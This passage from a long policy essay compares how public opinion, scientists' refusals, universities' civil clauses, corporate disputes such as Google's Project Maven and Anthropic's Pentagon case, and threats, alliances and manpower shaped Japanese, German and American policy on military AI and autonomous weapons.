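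Americans also took account of what other countries were doing. In an older survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30 percent of American internet users wanted AI developed for warfare, rising to 45 percent if adversaries were already developing it. The two findings are compatible because the experiment in four countries varied who the enemy was but not whether the enemy had such weapons.

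The same pattern appeared in the earlier survey on drone strikes, where legal and ethical warnings lowered support in Germany much as they had in the United States. Overall, the evidence is against the claim that Germans and Americans judge these weapons by different standards.

### Japan's many "don't knows"

There is much less evidence on Japan. The best comparison with the United States is *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024). For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Most of the questions analyzed were about stories, such as films in which machines rise up against people, and whether those stories had influenced respondents' views on regulation. The researchers read and sorted the written answers, and did not aim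 to generalize to each country's population.

The Japanese answers stand out for their uncertainty. When asked in the survey to explain how popular culture had influenced their views on regulating AI weapons, 76 percent of Japanese respondents answered that they did not know, compared with 42 percent of Americans. The question was difficult, and Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in East Asia tend to avoid extreme answers in surveys. Some Japanese respondents who answered "don't know" may therefore have held mild opinions that Americans would have stated.

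Japanese and American respondents who had something to say were both mostly negative about AI weapons, but they worried about different things. Many Americans feared that the wrong people would use the weapons or that the technology would malfunction. Some Japanese respondents objected to war itself, with answers such as "There should be no war", and one referred to Japan's "Peace Constitution". Bode and colleagues found such antimilitarist answers only in Japan.

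This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that a public with an antimilitarist tradition reasons differently. The evidence is still modest, because it comes from comments written by some of the 508 respondents. The survey also did not ask whether they would accept a drone that defends a Japanese island.

In polls that simply asked whether people supported or opposed autonomous weapons, the Japanese did not look especially antimilitarist. Bode and colleagues cite two such polls, which Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2018, 48 percent of Japanese respondents opposed the weapons, slightly fewer than in the United States and far fewer than in Germany. By 2020, opposition had risen to 59 percent in Japan and 55 percent in the United States. If many Japanese were unsure in 2018, the low figure may reflect hesitation more than approval. Either way, Japanese and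 German respondents answered differently despite their countries' shared antimilitarism.

### Ten years of Japanese newspaper debate

Sparse newspaper coverage may help explain their uncertainty. Bernhard Seidl's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), edited by Bächle and Bareis, examines how Japan's newspapers, parties and campaign groups discussed such weapons. He found 171 relevant articles in the three largest national newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, the *Asahi* and the *Mainichi*, between 2013 and April 2023, an average of fewer than six per newspaper per year.

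The tone was mostly critical. Almost half of the articles used the term "killer robot", usually without quotation marks, and about a third expressed fears about the technology, such as people losing control of it or wars becoming easier to start. Yet few editorials called for a ban, while far more called for strict rules and urged the Japanese government to take a leading role in writing them.

Seidl connects this expectation of leadership with Japan's lingering antimilitarism, but writes that only one of the 171 articles discussed the constitution. In that article, the robotics researcher Hirose Shigeru said that a country with a peace constitution must not cross certain lines. If Article 9 were central to how the Japanese think about autonomous weapons, journalists would probably mention it more often. Antimilitarism may have become such a settled assumption that they feel no need to mention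 it, but that explanation is almost impossible to test.

Science fiction was a more common reference, appearing in about a third of the articles. Writers often contrasted the murderous robot of the American *Terminator* films with Tetsuwan Atomu, the friendly robot boy known abroad as Astro Boy. Seidl notes that there is little real-life evidence that the Japanese are fond of robots, though some foreign observers have concluded that they are and that they may therefore find autonomous weapons easier to accept. Bode and colleagues found that their Japanese respondents were overwhelmingly negative about AI weapons, despite the country's long tradition of friendly fictional robots.

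The war in Ukraine began to shift the debate from imaginary robots to real drones. In the year after March 2022, the three newspapers published 22 articles that discussed autonomous weapons in connection with the war. One quoted an anonymous defense official who asked whether Japan could hold itself to ethical limits that countries like China would not accept. Antimilitarism does not easily answer this argument, which is about threat.

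### Do governments respond?

None of these studies directly tests whether public opinion changes policy, and Jungherr and colleagues leave that question open. A rough comparison of opinion with policy gives little support to the idea that it does. In the 2018 poll, 59 percent of Russians opposed autonomous weapons, the same share as in France. France later joined the call for negotiations on new rules, while Russia has worked to block them. Russia is not a democracy, so its government has less reason to follow public opinion, but majorities in the United States (52 percent) and Britain (54 percent) were also opposed, and neither government joined the call.

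Germany fits the theory better, since its public was among the most opposed to autonomous weapons in 2018 and its government has supported new international rules. But the governing parties appear to have dropped their promise of a ban from the 2025 coalition agreement, and a year later Germans still tended to call them morally unacceptable. This suggests that the promise did not depend on public opinion.

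Public opinion can still limit a government on an issue that voters care about. Seidl recounts that Abe Shinzō, Japan's prime minister from 2012 to 2020, hoped to abolish Article 9. The plan met fierce opposition in parliament and was unpopular with voters, so his government reinterpreted the article instead. The German Social Democrats refused armed drones in December 2020, perhaps partly to win votes.

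Autonomous weapons have not been that kind of issue in Japan. Seidl found nothing about them on the websites of the Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the postwar period, or of the main opposition party. The Japanese Communist Party criticized the weapons in three articles in its newspaper. Komeito, a party with Buddhist roots that was then the junior partner in the government, was by far the most active. It set up a working group on the subject, called for international regulation and advertised itself as ahead of the other parties. Campaign groups tried to reach the public directly, with a booklet for schools and a manga about killer robots, but the newspapers Seidl examined did not report on any of this work.

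The Japanese government seems to take public opinion into account when it explains its policy. According to Seidl, officials stress the shortage of recruits and the civilian benefits of autonomous technology, such as robots for nursing care and disaster relief, and say less about military advantages. He sees this as a way to reassure a society that is wary of anything military. It could mean that public opinion really limits what the government does, or that the government is trying to avoid such limits. A better test is whether the government gives up something it wants, and Japan's narrow pledge not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons requires it to give up little.

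The claim that governments respond to public opinion therefore has the least support of the three. Voters who have no firm view of a weapon are unlikely to punish a government for buying it. Pressure is more likely to come from small groups that know the technology and can refuse to work on it, as some researchers and technology employees have done.

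## Do universities and companies hold military AI back?

Armed forces need people who understand AI, and most of those people work at universities and private companies. If enough of them refuse to help, a government may have to wait for its weapons or pay more for them, even if parliament and voters support it. Scientists in Japan, universities in Germany, and employees and executives in the United States have all refused at some point. Japan offers the best evidence of what refusal achieves, because its defense ministry publishes yearly figures on who applies for its research money.

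### The Science Council's vows

The Science Council of Japan was founded in 1949. Its 210 members and roughly 2,000 associates represent the country's scientists, who number about 840,000, according to the French government note *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires* (France Diplomatie). In 1950 the Council vowed never to take part in research for the purpose of war. Its statement, reprinted in Science Council of Japan (2018), expresses remorse for how Japanese scientists had behaved until then. The Council repeated the vow in 1967, after news that the U.S. Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan.

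These vows are decades older than military AI and go further than the government's antimilitarism. The government's exclusively defensive policy allows weapons that protect Japan, but the vows contain no exception for defensive research. Some scientists have still interpreted them as allowing it, including Onishi Takashi, who was the Council's president when it reviewed the vows in 2017.

The defense ministry prompted the review by starting a fund for basic research in fiscal 2015. According to a Japan Times editorial (2017), the fund grew out of Prime Minister Abe's 2013 security strategy, which called for government, business and universities to work together on defense technology. In its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), the Council upheld both earlier vows and found that military research was in tension with academic freedom.

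The statement did not forbid anyone to apply. Pacific Sentinel (2017), a blog that reposted a news report on the draft, noted that it would not be binding but would probably affect universities' policies. The Council asked universities to review such applications themselves, and some responded by barring their researchers from applying, whatever the researchers themselves thought of the military.

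The Council and the ministry disagreed about how much control came with the grants. The Council objected that the fund had a clear military purpose and that officials would oversee the research. The ministry answers in its overview of the fund, *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*, that outside experts choose the projects, that its staff do not interfere in the research, and that scientists may publish their results. But freedom to publish does not address a scientist's objection to the purpose of the research, and the ministry still chooses the subjects. Its draft list for 2026, *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマ案*, has 23 themes, with AI first and the control of several uncrewed vehicles fourth.

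### Twelve years of applications

The ministry's overview gives the figures up to 2025. For 2026, J-CAST News' *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎* (2026) reports the applications. The 2026 budget and awards are from *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik based on reporting by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. "Universities" includes technical colleges and shared research institutes.

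| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | Other applications | University share | University awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 53% | 4 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 52% | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 21% | 0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 16% | 3 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 9% | 3 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 8% | 2 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 13% | 5 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 11% | 1 |
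| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 19% | 5 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 22% | 8 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 36% | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 52% | 30 |

The Council was probably not responsible for the whole fall in university applications from 58 to 9. The largest drop came in 2016, before the Council's statement, and applications from companies and public research institutes fell to the same degree that year. A more likely reason for that drop is that only 9 of the 109 applicants in 2015 had succeeded.

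The norm's effect is visible in later applications to the fund. In 2017 the ministry raised the fund's budget from ¥0.6 billion to ¥11 billion. Applications from companies and public institutes nearly quadrupled, but universities submitted one fewer than the year before. In 2019 universities submitted 9 applications and all other applicants submitted 92. Universities had the same access to the grants as other applicants. The largest grants, of up to ¥2 billion over five years, may suit companies better, but the fund also offers small ones that would suit a single laboratory.

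It is much less clear that the professors' refusal to take part slowed any research. Universities led 14 of the 109 projects the ministry funded from 2018 to 2022. The ministry kept this funding at around ¥10 billion a year and found other people to do the work. Some of them may have been less able than the professors who stayed away, but the figures don't measure ability.

### Why the universities came back

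University applications rose from 11 in 2022 to 291 in 2026. Defense Minister Koizumi Shinjirō welcomed the latest figure as a sign that academia's attitude to defense had clearly changed.

The ministry had also changed what it offered. Until 2025 it commissioned all the research it paid for. That year it added subsidies for researchers' own projects, which made up 29 of the 49 awards. In 2026 it added medicine to its list of themes, including the treatment of injuries and post-traumatic stress. Medical projects received 11 of the 47 awards that year, more than any other field, followed by materials with 7 and energy with 6. AI, the first theme on the list, therefore probably received no more than six. Researchers who apply for medical funding have not necessarily changed their minds about autonomous weapons.

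Japan's defence ministry now wants to make subsidies the normal form of support, partly to attract more universities and speed up the military use of AI, according to Phoenix TV's *日本防卫省拟改革科研体制 扩大与大学及民间企业合作* (2026).

Critics put more weight on money. An editorial in a regional newspaper, the Shinano Mainichi's *大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), compares the universities to a besieged town being starved into surrender, because state grants to national universities have shrunk since 2004. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) also cites financial pressure, along with geopolitical instability. A lack of money can't explain the timing alone, because universities were also short of money in 2019 and submitted only nine applications.

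The Council had softened by then. The scholar Matsuoka Misato told the South China Morning Post that the Council's position on technology with both civilian and military uses had become more balanced since 2022, according to Mulko (2026), *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*. Russia also invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the figures cannot be used to separate the effect of the Council's new tone from that of the war.

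Shinshu University, in Nagano, shows how much depended on university rules. It had barred grant applications because the military might use the results. In November 2025 its leaders lifted the ban over the objections of some staff and students. Less than a year later, the university won three grants, one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. Some of its researchers had evidently been willing to take the money if the university allowed it. If that is typical, the low figures of 2017 to 2022 overstate how many Japanese scientists personally objected to military research.

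Gray's test, that culture changes slowly, supports the same conclusion. Beliefs that go back to 1950 should not vanish in four years, but rules and reputations can change that fast. A university that applies after dozens of others attracts far less criticism than the first applicant did.

### A new legal status for the Council

The government has also pressured the Council. In 2020 Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide refused to appoint 6 of its 105 nominees, according to *Leakage of Dual-Use Technology via Japanese Academia*, a critique of the Council by the think tank JFSS. A law passed in 2025 turned the Council from a state body into a special corporation on October 1, 2026. Its new president, Katō Kazuto, promised to protect its independence, according to *学術会議が法人に* (2026), in the Communist Party's newspaper Akahata.

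Supporters and opponents of the law both say they want an independent Council. The government argued that a body outside the state is freer to criticize it, but the Shinano Mainichi newspaper says the change gives the government more room to interfere. The prime minister no longer appoints the members, so cannot reject nominees as Suga did, but does appoint the new corporation's auditors. Whether the Council becomes more independent will depend on how those auditors behave.

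The reform did not cause the universities' return, because applications had been growing since 2023 and the new status took effect only after the 2026 applications were in. The reform could matter the next time the Council wants to object, which may be soon. Akahata reported in November that the ministry plans to commission universities to do research for weapons development from fiscal 2027 (*武器開発研究 大学に委託*, 2026). The newspaper opposes the plan, but if its report is accurate, the plan will be a better test of academic antimilitarism than grants for hydrogen storage or trauma medicine.

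### German civil clauses

In Germany, individual universities commit themselves to peaceful research by adopting civil clauses (*Zivilklauseln*). No single body speaks for German scientists on this question as the Science Council does in Japan. The University of Bremen adopted an early clause in 1986. Campaigners count about 70, so about one in six of Germany's roughly 420 universities and colleges has one.

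Civil clauses are weaker than they sound, because many state an aim without saying who enforces it, and because Article 5 of the Basic Law protects each professor's freedom of research, which arguably includes the freedom to work for the Bundeswehr. The Bundeswehr also has two universities, and several institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied research organization, specialize in defense. Without yearly figures like the Japanese ones, it is hard to tell whether the clauses have prevented much research or mostly moved it to institutions like these.

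Universities can also repeal their civil clauses. Four universities in the state of Hesse had one in July 2026. Kassel was considering a change and the other three were keeping theirs, according to n-tv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026). Hog (2026) reports in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* that by November Kassel's ban on military research was in serious doubt and opponents of the change were protesting.

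In July 2024, Bavaria's parliament passed a law that forbids civil clauses at state universities and allows the Bundeswehr and NATO allies to use the universities' research. Few if any Bavarian universities had a clause, so the law mainly keeps them from adopting one. A teachers' union and peace groups challenged the law before the Bavarian Constitutional Court in 2025.

Both supporters and opponents of the Bavarian law appeal to academic freedom. Opponents mean a university's freedom to decide what kind of research it stands for, while supporters mean a researcher's freedom to take on military work. The Japanese Council had also invoked academic freedom against the defense ministry in 2017. Because either side can use the principle, an appeal to it is weak evidence of whether someone is antimilitarist.

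The universities' clauses do not bind companies, which is a larger gap. Helsing was founded in Munich in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to sell AI to the armed forces of democracies. It makes the HX-2 munition that Germany ordered in February 2026, and investors valued it at about €12 billion in 2025. Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify, is one of its main backers. Several bands took their music off Spotify in protest, but the Bundestag's budget committee still approved the HX-2.

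Helsing's rise counts somewhat against the cultural explanation. If most German engineers and investors shared the antimilitarism of the 1980s, the company should have had trouble hiring and raising money. But it needs only a small minority of each group, and some of its money came from abroad.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known refusal by technology workers to do military work took place in the United States. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use software to find objects in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google supplied some of the AI. When employees found out, about 4,000 signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned.

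Google gave the employees much of what they wanted. In June 2018 it decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles did not rule out all military work. The employees had no formal power over the contract, but Google had reason to listen because skilled AI engineers were scarce and could easily find jobs elsewhere.

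Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, arguing that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. That July, Google was one of four companies to receive Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and by 2026 Maven was helping officers choose targets in the war with Iran. For nearly seven years the employees changed what Google did, but they do not seem to have delayed Maven by much, because the Pentagon could hire another company. Some of them may have wanted only to avoid taking part themselves, and they succeeded for a while.

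### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received another of the July 2025 contracts. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers. But it kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the later court opinion.

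These limits clashed with Hegseth's January 2026 order that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", a step beyond ending the contract and buying from a competitor. Such findings are more familiar from disputes over Chinese and Russian suppliers. Three days later, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

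Because the department had relied on two separate legal designations, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was weighing its options, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

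The Pentagon has a serious argument. Elected governments are accountable for how their armed forces fight, and a company that reserves the right to forbid lawful uses takes over part of that decision. Commanders also need to know that software will work when they need it. These are reasons to choose a different supplier, but they are much weaker grounds for a security finding against a company that had stated its limits openly in its contract.

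Anthropic's limits were also narrow. The company risked a great deal to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, but its limits still allowed software that suggests targets to people. The war with Iran began two days after the refusal, and neither prohibition covered Claude's reported use in Maven, because officers were supposed to approve each target.

### What the objectors could withhold

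| Who objected | What they could withhold | How governments responded | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Science Council and universities | Researchers' access to the ministry's fund | Added subsidies and medical themes; changed the Council's status | Very few university applications from 2017 to 2022 |
| German universities | Research at their own institutions | Bavaria outlawed civil clauses | About 70 clauses, some under pressure |
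| Google employees | Their labor | The Pentagon used other companies | A pledge against weapons work, 2018 to 2025 |
| Anthropic | Its models, for two uses | The Pentagon excluded it as a security risk | Limits kept, military business largely lost, dispute unresolved |

In each case the objectors controlled little beyond their own work. A refusal delays a program only if the armed forces cannot find a substitute, and so far they usually have found one. Anthropic may have had the best chance of delaying a program, since only a few companies make models as capable as Claude, but the Pentagon was willing to lose the company as a supplier.

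A refusal can still have indirect effects. The dispute with Anthropic drew attention to autonomous weapons in the months before a Senate committee voted to require human judgment by law. However, the president's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 is the more obvious cause of that vote.

### Refusal without an antimilitarist tradition

The American cases show that people can refuse military work even in a country with great confidence in military technology. They had a precedent in 1973, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave up its Draper Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, after years of student protest during the Vietnam War.

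The two recent refusals had quite different motives. Many of Google's protesters did not want to help with war at all, an attitude similar to that of the Japanese scientists of 1950. Anthropic sold to the military but objected to two uses of its models. Its worry about reliability is similar to the one behind the Pentagon's own testing requirements, and its worry about surveillance belongs to an American tradition of distrusting the government at home. Only the Google protest looks like antimilitarism, and it was limited to one company's workforce. Twomey's argument that single organizations have more unified cultures than nations fits both cases well.

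National culture is also a poor explanation for how long refusals last. Google kept its pledge for nearly seven years, and Japanese universities largely stayed away from the fund for about six. Culture may better explain how far a refusal spreads. Google's competitors took over the work it gave up, whereas most Japanese universities held back together, influenced by a national body and the memory of the war. Even then, the defense ministry gave most of its money to companies and public institutes, which shared the universities' national culture.

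## Do threats, alliances, industry or manpower explain more?

Japan and Germany signed the landmine treaty in 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty in 2008, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. By 2025 Germany was calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but Japan was not. Both countries' antimilitarism was decades old when they signed the earlier treaties, so it cannot by itself explain why they later took different positions. The other possible explanations are the threats each country faces, its alliances, its industry and its shortage of soldiers.

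### Danger and the timing of decisions

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 alarmed Germany and Japan, and both began to increase military spending. Chancellor Scholz announced Germany's special fund within days, and Japan's cabinet adopted its new strategy ten months later. But Japan also faced threats closer to home that year. In August, Chinese missiles landed in waters off Japan during exercises around Taiwan, and in October a North Korean missile flew over the north of the country. The timing supports an explanation based on threat, but it can't show which threat mattered most.

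Later Chinese activity explains Japan's decisions less well. The cabinet planned the buildup in December 2022, and the defense ministry published its first AI policy in July 2024. The incidents listed in *The personnel base of the Japan Self-Defense Forces* (Sato, 2025) came afterward. In August 2024 a Chinese military aircraft entered Japanese airspace for the first time, and in June 2025 a fighter from a Chinese carrier came within about 45 meters of a Japanese patrol plane. Two months later, the ministry asked for roughly three times as much money for uncrewed systems as the year before. The incidents probably made that request easier to defend.

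Chinese drones give Japan a more specific reason to automate. They now fly regularly around Taiwan and over the East China Sea, and Japan sends crewed fighters to intercept them. Sato worries that Japan can't sustain this, because intercepting a drone takes more people and money than flying one. A country could share that worry whatever it believed about the use of force.

In Germany, fear of Russia explains the loitering munitions better than it explains the armed Heron TP drone, because the SPD's project group had accepted the drone before Russia invaded Ukraine. Even the munitions took four years, because the government first needed a way around its borrowing limit and German companies needed a product to sell.

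Germany and the United States moved toward looser rules on military AI, as one would expect if threats determined policy. Germany's governing parties dropped their promise of an international ban, and the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive. Japan instead introduced its first review procedure for military AI in June 2025, the month of the near miss with the Chinese fighter. But a ministry about to develop many new systems needs such a procedure, so Japan's may be a by-product of the buildup.

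Threats are weakest as an explanation at the UN. Fear of Russia or China should have led both countries to oppose limits that those rivals would escape. But Germany and its partners proposed the two-tier approach the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and Germany joined the call for negotiations in the fourth year of the war. Finland and Norway, which border Russia, did the same.

Japan fits the prediction better, but its position did not change as the danger grew. In a 2024 paper, its diplomats called the security environment "challenging", and Japan (2025) called it "extremely severe". In both papers, Japan asked for "effective rules" under the CCW.

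### The company each country keeps

Germany works through NATO, the EU and its partnership with France, but NATO and the EU had no common position for it to follow. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 14 of the EU's 27 members and 16 of NATO's 32 among the countries that called for negotiations. That is two more NATO members than Article 36 counted.

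Smaller groups were much more consistent. Six of the seven countries that wrote the two-tier paper in 2022 signed the call in 2025. The exception was the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks. None of the seven countries behind the 2023 draft articles, a group that includes Japan and the United States, signed the call.

This pattern raises a problem for the cultural explanation of Germany's position. France, a nuclear power that has often fought abroad, sided with Germany in 2017, 2022, 2025 and 2026, so a country evidently doesn't need German antimilitarism to reach the same position. The pattern does not prove that governments follow their partners, since they may choose co-authors who already agree with them.

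Germany also has more room to disagree with Washington than Japan does. Sakaki and colleagues contrast the Bundeswehr's place in NATO's multilateral command structure with Japan's strictly bilateral and less formal military ties to the United States. In 2003 Germany joined France in opposing the invasion of Iraq in the UN Security Council. If Japan had joined the 2025 call for negotiations, it would have broken with every government that had worked with it on the draft articles, including the United States, its only treaty ally.

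Japan voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2025 after the United States had turned against it, which is modest evidence that Japan does not simply copy its ally. The two countries have not split in this way over the legal form of new rules. In a paper of November 4, 2026, the United States argued that a nonbinding text would be easier to update and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Japan had recommended codes of conduct and guidelines two years earlier, so it did not have to change its position to agree. The newspaper found no public record of what Japan said at the Review Conference, which would have been a better test of its independence than the General Assembly vote.

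### Was Japan's restraint only "buck-passing"?

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, doubts that antimilitarism explains even Japan's earlier restraint. In *Pacifism or Passing the Buck?* (2004), she examined the common view that antimilitarist norms had held Japan back since 1945, and argued that Japan had become one of the world's foremost military powers in spite of them. On this reading, Japan was buck-passing, which means leaving a costly task to another country that will probably do it anyway. Japan did less than it could because the United States was willing to do the rest.

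The theory also predicts that a buck-passer will do more when danger grows or its protector looks less reliable, even if its people's views on war stay the same. In 2015 Japan passed laws that let it help American forces in defensive operations. Lind's *Japan's Security Evolution* described the laws as the latest adjustment of an old strategy and called it misleading to announce the end of Japanese pacifism, as many observers had. By 2023 Lind thought the adjustment had gone much further, and her *The End of Japanese Buck-Passing* described Japan as America's most important ally.

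Both of the theory's conditions have held since then. Geopolitical Monitor links Prime Minister Takaichi's faster increase in defense spending to China, North Korea and doubts about how much the United States can do over the long term. AFP's *Pacifist Japan struggles to boost troops as China anxiety grows* (2025) reported that Washington has also pressed Japan to spend more. If Japan had merely been passing the buck, it would have had no objection in principle to armed drones and would have started buying them about when it did.

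Defenders of the cultural account can answer the charge of free-riding by pointing to Canada, which is also under American protection. Canada has fewer than half as many people as Germany but kept about as many troops on missions abroad, roughly 8,000, according to Sakaki and colleagues. If protection alone made allies passive, Canada should have sent fewer. This is a fair reply, though it applies more to Germany than to Japan, and more to troops than to weapons.

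Muninn's blog post *Testing Theories of Japanese Security Policy* (2004) relays a reader's objection that Lind had attacked a straw man, because scholars who study norms do not claim that power is irrelevant. Berger does not claim this, and neither do Sakaki and colleagues. But a theory that includes both norms and power needs to specify when each prevails, or it will fit any outcome.

Lind's account is open to a similar criticism, since "adjustment" can cover almost any change, just as "reinterpretation" can for the cultural school. Its advantage is that an analyst can measure danger and American reliability without looking at what Japan buys. Green, in *Strategies vs. Norms*, compared the two schools on Japanese security policy and also preferred the realist one, which includes buck-passing. That preference seems right for purchases since 2022, but buck-passing explains less about Japan's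 position at the UN. If Japan were buck-passing, its only reason to prefer guidelines to a treaty would be to please the United States, and the 2025 vote suggests that this was not always the priority.

### Companies mostly followed

Companies do not appear to have driven German policy on armed drones. In 2012 the demand came from the defense minister, not from firms with drones to sell. The aircraft Germany eventually leased, the Heron TP, was Israeli, although the European company Airbus managed the lease. Helsing began with software and presented its HX-2 attack drone only in December 2024. Parliament had agreed to arm the Heron TP more than two years earlier, and the political argument over armed drones was largely over.

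Companies may have had more influence over who got the money. Rheinmetall received its order two months after the two startups, and having three suppliers of similar munitions suits German industry. It is also a sensible precaution, because the ministry has not finished testing any of the weapons. Parliament cut the maximum size of the startups' contracts by more than half, which it probably would not have done if it were acting mainly for the companies.

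The industrial explanation fits Japan badly, because a government protecting its own drone makers would have bought from them first. Japan's largest known uncrewed purchase, the SeaGuardian, is American, and so is the smaller V-BAT.

Japan's diplomacy does reflect a broader industrial interest. In the *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations* (2024), the foreign ministry warned that rules aimed at particular technologies could have "chilling effects" on civilian innovation. Japan makes cars and robots, so the worry is natural, but Germany makes them too and supports negotiations. Japan was also arguing for rules that cover only weapons, which gives it no reason to object to a binding treaty with that limit.

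The industrial explanation is also wrong about the UN, where Japan is closer than Germany to the United States.

### Too few soldiers

Japan's forces are short of people, and the shortage will probably get worse. In March 2025 they had 220,252 of the 247,154 people they were authorized to have, or 89 percent. In the lower enlisted ranks the figure was only 61 percent. Sato also gives the number of Japanese aged 18 to 26, the main age group for recruiting:

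| Year | People aged 18 to 26 |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 17.43 million |
| 2024 | 10.2 million |
| 2034 (projected) | 9.17 million |
| 2044 (projected) | 7.16 million |

Japan's Self-Defense Forces had their worst recruiting year on record in fiscal 2023. They took in 9,959 people, 51 percent of their target, down from 66 percent the year before, according to Pacific Forum's *Respect without service* (2026). The percentage fell partly because the target was higher. The forces recruited about 1,800 fewer people than the year before, but matching that year's intake would still have met only 60 percent of the new target.

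Recruiting has since improved. Japan's forces hired 11,177 people in fiscal 2025, 14.9 percent more than the year before, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, June 16, 2026* (2026). Koizumi credited better pay and living conditions, among other measures.

Japanese officials have openly used the personnel shortage to justify automation. In August 2024 the defense ministry said it would invest in AI and automation to address the shortage, according to Reuters' *Japan's military to invest in AI to address recruitment crisis* (2024). The ministry had already made similar arguments in its AI policy, as had the foreign ministry in its paper for the UN.

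The government has also raised the maximum age for recruits from 26 to 32, and it wants women to make up 13 percent of the forces by March 2036, up from 9 percent, according to AFP's *Japan aims to boost women troops as it struggles to enlist* (2026). If the number of men stayed the same, meeting that target would add about 10,000 people, but the forces have nearly 27,000 vacancies. In 2022 the government decided not to raise the authorized total, so the forces have to take on new tasks with the same number of posts.

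This is good evidence that manpower matters in Japan, but the purchases only loosely match the shortage. A SeaGuardian still needs mechanics and pilots on the ground. Replacing attack helicopters with drones mostly saves aircrew, but the worst shortages are among privates. The ministry also tripled its budget request for uncrewed systems in a year when recruiting was recovering, so the long decline in the number of young people is a more plausible motive than any single bad recruiting year.

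The Bundeswehr is also short of soldiers. It had about 181,000 at the end of 2024, or 89 percent of the 203,000 it then aimed to reach. Japan's figure is also 89 percent, but it is a share of authorized posts rather than of a future target. Eva Högl, then parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, reported that the average age of German soldiers had risen to 34, from about 32 in 2019.

German politicians have rarely justified drones as a substitute for recruits. In 2020 the defense ministry wanted armed drones to protect soldiers, and in 2026 the arguments for loitering munitions were about Russia and the lessons of the war in Ukraine. Germany has responded to its shortage of soldiers mainly by trying to recruit more. In December 2025 the Bundestag passed a law creating a new military service, voluntary at first, to reach about 260,000 soldiers by the mid-2030s.

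### The predictions and the record

The table compares the earlier predictions with what happened. The last column marks outcomes that another cause would also have produced.

| If this decides | National rules | Purchases | Position at the UN | Who else predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared antimilitarism | Weak support: Japan somewhat stricter than the United States, Germany mainly in tone | Mixed: both later and smaller, but Japan's budget share is close to the American one; no figures on the gap in logistics software | Wrong: only Germany called for negotiations | Industry, for the lag behind the United States |
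| Two different antimilitarisms | Partly right: Germany still relies on parliament; Japan now accepts counterstrike weapons | Right about Japan's defensive systems; wrong about German joint programs and long debate | Right about Germany; partly right about Japan, which also wants international rules | Alliance, for the UN split; threat, for Japan's coastal defense |
| Threat | Right about Germany; wrong about Japan's new guidelines | Mostly right: both bought more after 2022, for their likeliest enemies | Fits Japan; wrong about Germany | Buck-passing and manpower, for Japan's buildup |
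| Alliance | Partly right: Japanese reviews resemble American ones | Partly right: Japan buys American aircraft; Germany equips a brigade that defends an ally | Mostly right, except that Japan did not follow the American "no" in 2025 | Two different antimilitarisms, for the UN split |
| Industry | Partly right: Germany has fewer public rules than Japan | Right about German munitions; wrong about Japan | Wrong: Japan is closer to the United States | Threat, for Germany's quick orders |
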